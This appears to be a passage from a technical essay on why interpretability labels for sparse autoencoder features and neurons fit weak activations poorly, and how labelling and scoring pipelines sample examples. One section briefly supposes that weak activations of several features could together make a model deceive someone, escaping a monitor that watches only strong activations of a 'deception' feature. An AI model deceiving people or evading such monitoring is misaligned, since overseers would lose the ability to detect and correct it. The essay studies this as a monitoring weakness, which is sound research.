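The confidence explanation is that the activation reflects the probability the model assigns to the concept being present. A language model processes text from left to right, so it often has incomplete evidence, especially when a letter is split into two tokens. If this explanation is right, weak activations should occur mostly on ambiguous text. Adding earlier text that resolves the ambiguity should raise the activation if the concept is present and remove it if not.

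In its simplest form, this explanation also predicts how fast specificity should rise. Since activations add to output scores on a log scale, each extra unit of activation should multiply the odds that the concept is present by the same factor. For the Arabic feature, the odds rise from 1:3 when it is barely active to 49:1 at activations above 5. These figures fit the prediction, but they would also fit any other rising curve, so testing it would require measuring the odds in many narrow activation bands.

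Confidence is a plausible explanation for the Arabic feature because the model has only one layer and is often uncertain. It is less plausible for the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, if half of its activations really are on text unrelated to the bridge. A model that capable should rarely be uncertain about whether such text relates to the bridge.

### When better wording would help

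A unit may respond most strongly to central examples of a concept and more weakly to related ones. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows a feature whose strongest activations relate to nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones seem to relate to international conflict more broadly, such as sending troops to Afghanistan and Iraq. If this explanation is right, activation should fall steadily as the input gets further from the central case. A researcher could test this by writing passages about atomic bombs, conventional missiles, troop movements, trade disputes and cookery, and checking whether activation falls in that order.

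If a label is only slightly wrong, a different description should fit both the strong and the weak firings. For example, if the nuclear weapons feature responds to "threats between states", a passage about generating power from atomic energy should barely activate it, even though that passage is closer to the original label than a passage about troops is. To check that the new label isn't just vaguer, researchers should also test it on fresh examples from every part of the range and compare how often it fits them with how often it fits random text.

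Neither explanation works for every feature. The same paper shows a Space Shuttle feature for which only some of the weaker activations are about spacecraft. If the others have no connection to the Shuttle, a label that also covered them would be too broad to be much use.

### A feature tilted by 20 degrees

The autoencoder may also have learned a slightly wrong direction. This would make the label fit worse mainly at weak activations, as a small example shows.

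Suppose a network represents two unrelated concepts, A and B, as directions at right angles. The autoencoder should have learned a feature that points exactly along A, but the feature is tilted 20° towards B. If A is present with strength a and B with strength b, the feature's activation is

a·cos 20° + b·sin 20° ≈ 0.94a + 0.34b

Concept A at strength 10 produces an activation of 9.4, and concept B at strength 10 produces 3.4. If neither concept is ever stronger than 10 and they never occur together, every activation above 3.4 comes from A. A labeller who reads the top-activating examples will see only A and name the feature after it.

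Activations below 3.4 could come from either concept. If A and B are equally common and their strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 10, A accounts for only 27% of these weak activations. If B is ten times as common as A, A's share falls to 3.5%, even though the tilt is the same. A feature's specificity at weak activations therefore depends heavily on how common the other concept is.

One remedy is to subtract 3.42, the largest activation that B can cause, and set negative results to zero. The table compares this with a cut-off that sets activations of 3.42 or less to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

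| Concept present | Original activation | After subtracting 3.42 | With a cut-off at 3.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at strength 10 | 9.4 | 6.0 | 9.4 |
| A at strength 5 | 4.7 | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| A at strength 3 | 2.8 | 0 | 0 |
| B at strength 10 | 3.4 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods raise specificity to 100% but miss A whenever its strength is below about 3.6, which lowers sensitivity from 100% to 64%. Subtraction also distorts the remaining activations, so that A at strength 10 produces nearly five times the activation of A at strength 5 instead of twice.

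*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes this as the core problem with ReLU, which uses a single threshold both to decide whether a feature fires and to set the point from which its strength is measured. JumpReLU works like the cut-off in the last column. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to sparse autoencoders to remove false positives without shrinking the other activations.

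Neither method corrects the direction, so the result depends on B never being stronger than 10. At strength 30, B would produce an activation of 10.3 and appear among the top examples. If B at strength 10 occurred with A at strength 2, the activation would be 5.3, and the label would be true even though most of the activation would come from B.

### Why an autoencoder might learn a tilted direction

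One possible cause is a limit on how many features can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested this on artificial data, where they knew the correct directions. They created five concepts with directions at right angles, each present in 40% of inputs, so an input contained two concepts on average. One concept tended to occur with each of the other four.

An autoencoder with an average of two active features learned all five concept directions perfectly. When the researchers lowered the average to 1.8 and started training from the correct directions, the features for four of the concepts all tilted towards the fifth, shared concept. When they made the shared concept tend to occur without the others, the features tilted away from it.

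This happens because training rewards accurate reconstruction. If the autoencoder can't activate a separate feature for every concept present, it can recover part of a missing concept by mixing it into the feature for a concept that usually accompanies it. In a larger test with 50 concepts and an average of 11 present, an autoencoder limited to five active features had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one given the correct directions and the same limit. A researcher choosing between them by reconstruction error would therefore pick the one with the wrong features.

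The correct directions in a real language model are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for an indirect sign of mixing. A feature for a single concept should have almost no overlap with most inputs, because most inputs don't contain the concept. A feature that mixes many concepts will overlap with more inputs. They measured this overlap in autoencoders for two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. In both, it rose sharply when the average number of active features per token fell below about 200. Text classifiers that used only a few features also worked best with autoencoders near that number. Many public autoencoders have fewer than 100 active features per token.

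This is strong evidence that too few active features can tilt a direction, since the artificial concepts didn't overlap and the training started from the right answer. It is weaker evidence about labels, because the study didn't measure specificity at each activation strength and the right number of active features probably varies between models and layers. Allowing too many active features also led to mixing.

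The result makes it harder to tell a tilted direction from a response to related cases. Concepts that occur together are often related, so a tilted Golden Gate Bridge feature would probably also respond weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. Retraining the autoencoder with more active features would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the weak response to landmarks disappears, the tilt was probably responsible, but if it persists across many settings, it more likely reflects how the model represents the bridge.

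### Interference between directions

A feature can give false activations even if it points exactly along its concept. A network with more concepts than dimensions can't place them all at right angles, and *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) describes how a positive overlap between two directions can cause spurious activations. If A and B are 70° apart, a feature that points exactly along A activates at 10 when A has strength 10 and at 3.4 when B has strength 10. These values are almost the same as in the tilted example, so you couldn't tell the two cases apart from a histogram of activations.

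With only two concepts, the autoencoder could avoid the problem by turning the feature 20° away from B. The feature would then be at right angles to B, which would make it more specific to A, and its activation for A would still be 9.4. But when there are more concepts than dimensions, there is generally no direction at right angles to all the other concepts.

Interference can also come from many concepts at once. Suppose an input contains 25 concepts other than A, each at strength 10, and each is equally likely to raise or lower the feature's activation by 0.5. The total will be at least 2.5 on about 21% of such inputs, but at least 7.5 on only 0.2%. Interference of this kind therefore produces many weak false activations and very few strong ones. The weak examples should have no common theme, whereas those caused by a tilt towards one concept should share that concept.

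The angles between feature directions are not enough to measure interference. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the effective interference between two features as the product of three quantities:

overlap of their directions × how often both fire × average product of their activations when both fire

Two features with very similar directions have an effective interference of zero if they never fire together. In the example with A and B 70° apart, the feature for A fires weakly whenever B is strong, so the overlap has an effect. A cut-off at 3.42 would remove that effect without changing the angle. Effective interference describes how features combine when the autoencoder rebuilds the model's activity, so a high value doesn't prove that a label is wrong.

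Costa and Tolooshams also point out that an autoencoder can use one direction to detect a feature and another to rebuild the activity. False activations depend on the detecting direction, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso plotted the rebuilding directions, which is another reason for caution about what their result implies for weak activations.

### A real second function

The network may also use the unit for two purposes, as it may with neuron 136, which responds strongly to snow sports and more weakly to dogs. Bricken and colleagues show that training can favour this even when the network isn't short of dimensions. They imagine one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common kinds of input, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires on one kind, the average prediction loss is about 0.8. If it fires on two kinds, the loss is about 0.7, because the neuron splits the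 four possibilities into two pairs.

This argument applies more to neurons than to autoencoder features, since autoencoders are trained to minimise squared error, which doesn't necessarily reward such sharing. It also doesn't explain why the second function would appear at weaker activations, because the imagined neuron activates at only one strength.

If a unit has a real second function, its weak examples should share a concept that the network uses the unit to handle. Switching the unit off on those examples should then worsen the network's predictions involving that concept. In the earlier example of a tilted feature, switching the feature off when B has strength 10 removes only 1.2 of B but subtracts 3.2 of A, even though A was absent. This would instead mainly affect predictions related to A.

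Bricken and colleagues ran a test like this on the Arabic feature, at strong activations and at activations about half as strong. In both ranges, switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic script. The only tokens it predicted better were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. This is good evidence against a second function at moderate activations, but the weakest activations, where most tokens are not Arabic, would need a separate test.

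### Comparing weak firings with strong ones

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* tests some of these predictions on many features at once, using a variant of its intruder test in which all five texts activate the same feature, but the intruder comes from a different tenth of the feature's firings than the other four. If a feature represents a single concept that is either present or absent, accuracy for every pair of tenths should be close to the 20% expected from guessing. If activation reflects the degree of one concept, distant tenths should be easier to tell apart than neighbouring ones, and accuracy shouldn't depend on which tenth supplies the four texts.

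The results fit neither prediction. Accuracy was 51% with four texts from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, but only about 13% with four weak texts and one strong one. The paper concludes that most of the features can't be both all-or-nothing and limited to one concept, and it finds no clear evidence of features that purely measure degree.

The grader chose the strong text less often than it would have by chance. One likely reason is that the strong text was the clearest example of what the group had in common, so one of the weak texts looked more out of place. That would fit a weak end that mixes real examples with unrelated text, which a tilted direction or interference would produce. However, some of the weak texts could also be distantly related to the concept in a way the grader missed.

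The autoencoders in this experiment had only 32 active features per token. If that was too few for the model, the limit may have caused some of the mixing, and repeating the test with more active features would show how much.

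## How much the weaker activations matter

The two Anthropic teams that measured the decline in specificity did not consider it a serious problem. Templeton and colleagues expected very weak activations not to mean much, and argued that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. The 2023 study of the Arabic feature had similarly argued that a label most needs to be right for large activations, because they change the model's predictions more.

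How much the weaker activations matter depends on how often they occur as well as on how large an effect each one has. If a unit fires weakly 100 times for every strong firing, and a strong firing has ten times the effect of a weak one, the weak firings still supply 91% of the total effect. It also depends on what the label is for. Someone explaining a single strong activation can ignore the weak ones, but they matter for working out what a unit contributes across a whole dataset.

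### Does a larger activation have a larger effect?

In the one-layer language model that contains the Arabic feature, the feature's effect on the tokens' scores is almost linear, so doubling its activation roughly doubles each change in the scores. The effect isn't exactly linear because the model rescales its activity before computing the scores.

Even when a feature's effect on a token's score is linear, its effect on the token's probability is not. Suppose each unit of activation adds 1 to the score, which is on a log scale. If the token's probability starts at 50%, an activation of 1 raises it to 73% and an activation of 5 raises it to 99%, so the second increase is about twice the first. If it starts at 0.1%, the same activations raise it to 0.27% and 13%, and the second increase is 75 times the first. How much more the stronger activation matters therefore depends on the token's starting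 probability, which varies with the text.

In deeper models, later layers process the change before it reaches the output. The 2023 researchers admit that their argument isn't conclusive there, because it relies on conjectures about how much of a deep network behaves linearly. They add that it must hold for small enough activations, since an effect has to shrink to zero as its cause does. That is true, but it doesn't establish how small the activations must be. Many newer features also never fire at very low values. A TopK autoencoder, for example, keeps only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features on each token and sets the rest to zero. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) found that the cut-off for keeping a feature was typically 6% to 15% of the highest score on the same token in the public TopK autoencoders it studied.

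Li switched off single features in a small language model, Pythia-70M, and predicted the next layer's feature activations by assuming that the layer responds linearly. The median error was 12% of the size of the true change for one public pair of autoencoders and 5% for autoencoders that Li trained. One layer's response therefore seems close to linear, though the errors could grow over the dozens of layers in a large model.

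Even a perfectly linear effect can be larger per unit of activation on some texts than on others. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) splits the average effect of removing a feature into two parts:

average activation × average responsiveness + covariance of the two

Responsiveness here means how much the output changes per unit of activation. The covariance is large if the feature tends to fire where the output is unusually responsive. Relative to the first part, its size is

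|correlation| × (SD ÷ mean of activation) × (SD ÷ mean of responsiveness)

where SD is the standard deviation. For a feature that fires on one token in 1,000 with exponentially distributed strengths, the middle factor is about 45. If the correlation is only 0.1 and the last factor is 0.5, the covariance is already more than twice as large as the product of the averages. Activations alone are therefore a poor guide to a rare feature's effect. A weak activation where the next word is wide open could matter more than a strong one where other features have already settled it.

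### Weighting by frequency, activation and effect

If every activation counts equally, weak activations dominate. When the 2020 researchers plotted the curve detector 3b:379 this way, its strong activations were too rare to see. They instead multiplied the probability of each activation level by the activation itself, because a neuron that barely fires passes on very little. This product is the level's contribution to the neuron's expected value, which shows how much of the neuron's total activation comes from that level.

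By this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% for 3b:379. The researchers considered this conservative because some later steps favour strong activations even more. For example, max pooling keeps only the highest value in each neighbourhood. They attributed the other 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. The faint curves they found make labelling errors plausible, but 55% is still modest for one of the best-understood neurons in the network, especially as it includes imperfect curves.

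Weighting by activation also helps the strong end less than one might expect. For the exponential unit in the first section, the share of total activation that comes from firings above a value a is (1 + a)·e⁻ᵃ. With 10,000 firings:

- Firings above half the maximum are 1% of all firings and supply about 6% of total activation.
- The strongest tenth of firings supplies about 33%.

A commenter on *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* proposed the same weighting for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, dividing its total activation on text about the bridge by its total activation on all text. By the essay's estimate, the label fits fewer than 10% of the feature's firings. If those are the strongest firings and the strengths are exponentially distributed, the label covers at most a third of the total activation. That share could be much higher than 10%, but most of the activation would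 still be on text that isn't about the bridge.

Total activation is only a stand-in for effect, which Oikarinen and Weng measured directly in ResNet-50. They set one channel at a time to zero and calculated its impact on each image:

impact = ½ × (change in accuracy − change in loss)

Both changes compare the network with the channel to the network without it. For each image, the change in accuracy is 1 if the network is right only with the channel, −1 if it is right only without it, and 0 otherwise. This value is divided by the number of images the network gets right. The change in loss is expressed as a share of the network's total loss. Impact is therefore positive when the channel helps.

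Oikarinen and Weng then ranked the images by how strongly they activated the channel. Top Impact, written TI(β), is the share of the channel's effect that comes from the top fraction β of images:

TI(β) = sum of |impact| over the top β of images ÷ sum of |impact| over all images

If strongly activating images were no more important than others, TI(β) would equal β. The table gives averages over the channels.

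| Images included | First layer | Last group of layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

The 15 images with the strongest activations (the top 0.03%) have about nine times the average effect per image, but there are so few of them that they account for a tiny share of the total effect. The weaker half of the images accounts for more than a fifth of it.

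However, Top Impact adds up absolute effects, so random effects count as much as helpful ones. Suppose a channel improves the network's answer by 8 points on each of its 100 strongest images, and shifts it by 1 point on each of the other 49,900, helping or hurting at random. Top Impact for the strongest 0.2% is then 800 out of 50,700, or 1.6%, almost exactly the measured figure. But the random shifts mostly cancel, leaving a net effect of around 220 points in either direction, compared with an improvement of 800 points from the strongest images. A channel that improves the answer on every image could also get the same score.

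Setting a channel to zero may also exaggerate the importance of ordinary images. If a channel's activation is usually about 2, zero is an unusual input for later layers, which were trained mostly on values near 2. Replacing the activation with its average instead would barely change it for typical images, so the measured effect would come mostly from unusual ones. Repeating the experiment this way, and comparing the results with those from random changes of the same size, would show how much of the spread is an artifact of using zero.

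### Removing one part of the range

Another approach is to remove only the activations in one part of the range. La Rosa and colleagues did this with the five clusters for which they had found separate formulas, and counted how often the network's prediction changed.

| Activations removed | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| Cluster 1 (weakest) | 9.7% |
| Cluster 2 | 12.9% |
| Cluster 3 | 12.3% |
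| Cluster 4 | 11.6% |
| Cluster 5 (strongest) | 13.8% |
| Top 0.5%, the usual basis for labels | 12.9% |

They reason that removing a range the network doesn't use should never change a prediction, so they conclude that the full range affects its decisions. Removing the lower ranges had almost as much effect as removing the top one. Removing even the weakest cluster, where most formulas looked like those from an untrained network, changed nearly one prediction in ten.

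This is good evidence that the weaker activations matter collectively, but it doesn't show that a typical weak activation matters as much as a strong one. Weak activations are far more common, so removing a low range alters many more values than removing a high one. Removing activations can also change a prediction without making it worse, and the experiment didn't include a comparison in which the same amount of activation was removed at random.

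Haider and colleagues compared masking whole neurons in language models with masking them only when their activation fell in the range for one concept. Masking only the range reduced the damage to other concepts by up to 25 percentage points, or up to 14 in Llama. In most settings it also preserved performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The activations outside the range therefore mattered for other concepts. Some of the improvement is unsurprising, though, because masking a range alters fewer activations.

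*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar comparison across locations in an image. Suppressing a feature only where it fired most strongly had almost no effect on the classifier's output, while suppressing it everywhere had a larger but still small effect. The predicted class never changed in either case. The study covered only eight selected features.

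### Rounding weak activations to zero

If weak activations are mostly unhelpful, an autoencoder could discard them. Templeton and colleagues observed that setting activations below a threshold to zero can improve specificity at the weak end of the activation range without adding much reconstruction error.

This is partly because the error is squared. Removing an activation of size f adds roughly f² to the error, so removing an activation of 0.5 adds a hundredth as much error as removing one of 5. But if the effect on the output is linear, the smaller activation has a tenth of the effect of the larger one. The table shows what different thresholds would remove from the exponential unit.

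| Threshold | Firings removed | Total activation removed | Squared activation removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 9% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 63% | 26% | 8% |
| 2.3 | 90% | 67% | 40% |
| 4.6 (half the maximum) | 99% | 94% | 84% |

A threshold of 0.5 removes many firings with little loss by any measure. A threshold of 1 still adds little reconstruction error, but it removes a quarter of the unit's total activation. The observation by Templeton and colleagues is therefore a good reason not to worry about the faintest activations, but it doesn't extend to moderate ones.

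Newer autoencoders have a threshold built in. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give the encoder two paths. One path, g, decides whether a feature is on, and the other, m, estimates how strongly:

activation = [g(x) > 0] × max(0, m(x))

The bracket is 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. The training penalty on active features applies only to g, so it doesn't directly shrink the activations of features that are on. In the standard design, both paths use the same direction and differ only in scale and offset. This makes the gated autoencoder equivalent to one with JumpReLU.

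Gated autoencoders needed about half as many active features as ordinary ones to achieve similar reconstruction quality. In a blind comparison, raters found the features of the two types about equally interpretable. But the raters were trying to explain the highest activations in particular, so the comparison provides little evidence about weaker activations.

In a JumpReLU autoencoder, the threshold depends on how useful weak activations are for reconstruction, not on whether they fit a label. Rajamanoharan and colleagues apply a fixed penalty for every active feature, however weak its activation. Raising a feature's threshold avoids this penalty on its weakest activations but adds reconstruction error, and training pushes the threshold toward the point where the two effects balance. The older penalty was proportional to activation, so it barely discouraged weak activations. JumpReLU should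 therefore remove many of them, but a tilted feature could still fire weakly for a second concept if that improves the reconstruction enough.

Features can still fire too often in autoencoders that use thresholds. Both JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders had more features that fired on over 10% of tokens than gated autoencoders did, and in JumpReLU autoencoders these features tended to be less interpretable. But fewer than 80 of about 131,000 features fired this often.

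A hard cut-off can also make features unstable. In five public pairs of TopK autoencoders, Li found that switching off one feature changed the set of active features in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Reducing its activation by 10% changed the set in 19% to 25% of cases. A feature that crosses the cut-off jumps between zero and a value near the cut-off. When the set of active features changed, these jumps accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in the next layer's feature activations. In a pair of ReLU autoencoders, where features can fade in gradually, crossings accounted for only 5%.

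The jumps seem to exaggerate what happens in the model. When Li converted them back into the model's own activity, they implied a larger change than the one that occurred in the model. A feature just below the cut-off disappears from the list of active features, but the activity that almost triggered it remains in the model and can still affect the output.

### Could weak activations carry other computations?

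Ignoring weak activations is riskier if the model uses them in a way nobody has identified. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* gives the example of shutting down an AI system if a "code error" feature fires too much. This would cause false alarms because the feature also fires on many things that aren't code errors.

The commenter who proposed weighting by activation replied that removing small activations harms a model's predictions less than removing large ones, but still harms them. If the feature's weaker activations are part of other computations, switching the feature off should make the model worse at other tasks. The commenter also suggested that weak activations of several features with other labels could together cause the model to write faulty code or deceive someone. Someone monitoring only strong activations of a "deception" feature would miss this.

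The commenter cited evidence against it from an Anthropic experiment, in which switching off the code error feature made the model respond to faulty code as if it had no error. This is good evidence that the feature matters for recognising errors, but weaker evidence about combinations of weak activations, because the experiment tested one feature on inputs that clearly contained the labelled concept.

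The combined effect of many weak activations depends on how consistently they push the output in the same direction. The autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues trained had, on average, fewer than 300 active features per token. Suppose 200 of these are weakly active, and each moves one output token's score by 0.1. If each is equally likely to raise or lower the score, independently of the others, their combined effect is typically about 1.4, less than that of a single strong feature that moves the score by 3. If they all push the same way, their combined effect is 20. Training favors aligning these effects wherever that improves the model's predictions, so we can't assume that they cancel.

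The essay suggests that, for interpretation, it might help to pretend that each feature turns on only at about half its maximum. This would give a reader a short list of strongly active concepts, but in the exponential example it would hide 94% of the feature's total activation. As an easy check, the essay proposes counting how many tokens have at least one feature above half its maximum. If few do, the short list would usually be empty. A more demanding test would be to remove every activation below that level and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting text.

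### Image classifiers and sparse features

Top Impact and the five-cluster experiment both come from image classifiers, and sparse features may behave differently. Top Impact ranks all inputs, but a sparse feature is off on nearly all of them. Suppose a feature fires on one token in 1,000 and its effect at each token is proportional to its activation. The top 0.1% of tokens then account for its entire effect, whereas in ResNet-50 the top 0.2% of images account for only 1.5%. The difference arises because the feature rarely fires, and it doesn't show that the weak firings are unimportant. If the feature's activations when it fires are exponentially distributed, the weakest 90% of them still account for two thirds of its effect.

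Image classifiers also combine activity from many places. ResNet-50 averages each channel over the whole image just before the final classification step, so faint activations in many locations can add up. A language model makes a prediction at every token, so a faint false firing mainly affects the prediction at its own token, although it can also affect later ones.

A polysemantic neuron's moderate activations may be essential to some of its concepts. A feature's weak activations may matter less, because autoencoder training discourages extra firings. Researchers could test this by dividing a feature's firings into equal-sized groups by strength, removing one group at a time, and recording whether the model's predictions get better or worse.

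## Which examples the labeller and the scorer see

A label is unlikely to fit a unit's moderate and weak activations if the process that produces it never samples them. An automated pipeline samples activations twice, once to write the label and again to test it on new text, and either sample can leave out the weak activations.

| Labeller sees | Scorer sees | What happens to the weak end |
|---|---|---|
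| Strong firings | Strong firings and random text | Nothing checks it, so a label that ignores it can score perfectly |
| Strong firings | Firings of every strength | The label may not cover it, but the score shows the misfit |
| Firings of every strength | Strong firings and random text | The label may cover it, but the score gives no credit for that |
| Firings of every strength | Firings of every strength | The label may cover it, and the score shows how well |

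### Strong excerpts and random ones

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used excerpts that strongly activated each neuron both to label it and to score the label. GPT-4 labelled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL from the excerpts that activated them most. The team then scored each label by having GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations from it and measuring how well the predictions correlated with the real activations, a method called simulation scoring.

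Accounts differ on how many excerpts the labeller saw. Oikarinen and Weng say five, while Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a summary written for a class, say the top 20 out of 50,000. Even 20 would be only one excerpt in 2,500. Atkinson and Feucht report that the team got better labels from strong examples than from random ones. This may be partly because random text contains so few firings. If the team compared the two on a test that favoured strong activations, the test would also have given the strong examples an advantage.

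The team scored labels on two kinds of sample. "Random-only" scoring uses excerpts chosen without regard to activation, and "top-and-random" scoring mixes random excerpts with some of those that activate the neuron most strongly. Random-only scoring better reflects how the neuron behaves on ordinary text, but most neurons fire rarely, so a small random sample may contain hardly any firings to predict. Atkinson and Feucht describe the scores as generally quite low, and the top-and-random scores as more encouraging.

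Even the top-and-random scores were low for most neurons. In layer 10 they averaged 0.147, so the predictions accounted for about 2% of the variation in activation. The team also searched the same layer for directions that were easier to explain than single neurons, and these averaged 0.718, or about 52% of the variation. A direction could reach that score even if its explanation fit only the top of its activation range.

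OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, and said these labels accounted for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior". Limiting the claim to top activations was appropriate, because when Huang and colleagues tested labels from this group on text that activated the neurons, drawn from a large corpus, only half of that text fit the label.

### Why rare firing makes the test easier

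The problem is worse for sparse autoencoder features because they fire rarely. Bricken and colleagues say their features typically fire on between one token in a thousand and one in a million. They point out that top-and-random scoring therefore mostly tests whether a label can separate a feature's large activations from zero.

Suppose the random half of a test contains five excerpts of 64 tokens each, or 320 tokens in all. A feature that fires on one token in 1,000 has a 27% chance of firing at least once in them, and a feature that fires on one token in a million has a 0.03% chance. The random excerpts therefore supply mostly zeros, and almost every activation above zero comes from the strong excerpts. The strong excerpts may include weakly activating tokens near the peak, but these share a context with a strong activation and aren't typical of weak firings elsewhere.

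The exponential unit from the first section shows how much this can inflate a score. Assume that it fires on one token in 1,000 and that its label fits only the firings above half the maximum, which are 1% of the total. Assume also that the simulator is perfect, predicting the exact activation wherever the label fits and zero everywhere else. On a top-and-random sample, the correlation will usually be close to 1. On a very large random sample it will be about

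√(share of squared activation on which the label fits) = √0.16 = 0.40

The two tests use the same label and simulator and differ only in the text. Random-only scoring is the fairer test here, but it is rarely practical. The strong firings occur on just one token in 100,000, so measuring the 0.40 would mean simulating millions of tokens for a single feature.

Deliberately sampling the middle of the range takes fewer resources. The data OpenAI released with its labels already made this possible. For each neuron, it includes random samples from several activation quantiles, as well as the strongest excerpts and fully random text.

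### Two examples from each interval

Bricken and colleagues showed both the labeller and the scorer examples from across the activation range. They used the language model Claude 2 in both roles and drew the examples from 13 equally wide activation intervals (their human ratings used 11).

| Type of example | Labeller | Scorer |
|---|---|---|
| From the strongest interval | 10 | 6 |
| From the 12 other intervals, two each | 24 | 24 |
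| Completely random text | 5 | 10 |
| The strongest tokens in other contexts | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 49 | 60 |

The last type of example penalizes labels that are too broad. If a feature fires on "the" in text about machine learning, these examples contain "the" in text about other subjects. A label that mentions only the word "the" would predict firing on all of them and score lower.

The labeller also saw which interval each example came from and which output tokens the feature promoted or suppressed most. The scorer saw neither. The team shuffled the scorer's examples and kept them separate from the labeller's. Each of the 60 examples was nine tokens long, so Claude made 540 predictions per feature. The score was a rank correlation, which measures how well the predictions ordered the tokens by activation. Features scored significantly better than neurons.

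This tests the whole range much better than top-and-random scoring does, but it still gives little weight to typical firings. For the exponential unit, the lowest of 13 intervals holds 51% of all firings but supplies only two of the 34 examples that the labeller gets from the intervals, and two of the scorer's 30. A label that failed on both of the scorer's examples would score only slightly lower.

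Some of the weakest firings may also reach the labeller as zeros, because the pipeline converts activations to whole numbers from 0 to 9. If it scales them in proportion to the maximum and rounds to the nearest whole number, 40% of the exponential unit's firings become 0. A finer scale for small values would fix this.

A high score across the range also doesn't show that a feature reflects something the model has learned. The team trained another autoencoder on a copy of the language model with randomly shuffled weights. The features from the shuffled model had a higher median score than those from the real model. Many of these features fired on a single token, even in the weakest intervals, which made their activations very easy to predict.

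### Sampling by count, with cheaper tests

In July 2024 EleutherAI, a research group that develops open-source AI tools, published a pipeline that samples by quantile instead. It replaced simulation with two tests that only require yes-or-no answers:

- **Detection:** a model judges whole passages, as the first section described. The original version used five firing passages from each tenth of the feature's firings, plus 20 on which the feature was off.
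- **Fuzzing:** the passages have some tokens marked, and the model says whether the marks are on tokens that fit the label. The original version used seven firing passages from each tenth, with the marks in the right place in five and on randomly chosen inactive tokens in the other two.

EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 this way would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. The lower cost lets researchers test labels on many more examples from the weak end of the activation range.

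The two tests can disagree sharply. Paulo and colleagues, who extended the pipeline, describe a feature labelled "verbs that link a subject to additional information". It scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, where guessing gives about 0.5. In fuzzing, the words "is needed" were marked in a sentence, so the scorer could match them to the label. The label was little help in detection, which has no marks, because nearly every English sentence contains such a verb.

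EleutherAI found that the scorer in the 2024 version of fuzzing failed to recognise wrongly marked passages, even though the marks were on random tokens. A good score from that version therefore shows that the scorer accepted correct marks, but not that it would have rejected incorrect ones.

The version by Paulo and colleagues gives the labeller 40 passages of 32 tokens each on which the feature fires. The test uses 100 passages on which it fires, ten from each tenth of the firings, and 100 on which it is off. Keeping the labelling and test passages separate therefore takes at least 140 firings. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B model, about 30% of the features in a typical layer fired no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens, and half of those never fired. Sampling the whole range properly would require much more text for many rare features.

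How the pipeline displays an example can also hide weak activations. EleutherAI's version has an option to highlight only tokens whose activation exceeds some fraction of the example's maximum, and in one application that threshold was 70%. The labeller could then see a passage with no sign that the feature had fired weakly on several of its words.

### How much wider sampling helps

Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the labeller's examples on the Gemma 2 9B autoencoder. The table gives the median scores. With real labels, the scores for the middle half of features spanned about 0.2 on each test.

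| Labeller's examples | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest firings | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random firings | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each quantile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (a random label) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

A small model measures how closely each passage matches the label in meaning. The embedding score is the chance that a passage on which the neuron or feature fires matches the label more closely than a passage on which it doesn't.

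Random and quantile sampling give almost the same results, as expected. A random sample of 40 firings contains, on average, four from each activation decile, so the labeller sees similar examples under both methods.

The paper reports that sampling beyond the strongest examples significantly improves the scores, but the gain is small. Detection accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.74, which is four more passages classified correctly out of 200. Giving the labeller 40 examples instead of ten raised detection accuracy by 0.03, slightly more than switching from top examples to quantiles did. Labels made from the strongest examples did best on the embedding score, but this is weaker evidence because that score agreed with human ratings much less than fuzzing and detection did.

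The test also favours labels based on examples from across the activation range, because it draws its firing passages from that same range. EleutherAI acknowledged this in 2024, noting that scores should rise when the labeller's and scorer's examples follow the same distribution. When the firings were split into tenths by strength, all the labels fit worse at weak activations, but accuracy fell faster for labels based on the strongest examples. Those labels were also better at rejecting passages on which the feature was off. They might well have scored higher than the others if the test had used only strong firings.

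The gain is still real for someone who treats any activation above zero as a sign of the concept, because they need a label that fits all the firings and a test that counts each one equally. If total activation matters more, the test should give stronger firings more weight. In the exponential example, the strongest tenth of firings supplies 33% of the activation but only 10% of the test's firing passages. Tripling the weight of that tenth could shrink or reverse a gap of two points.

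The non-firing passages probably favour the wider labels too. Paulo and colleagues note that most features fire on less than 0.1% of the text, so random passages are rarely similar to the ones that activate the feature. If a label is somewhat too broad, the scorer will seldom see a non-firing passage that fits it.

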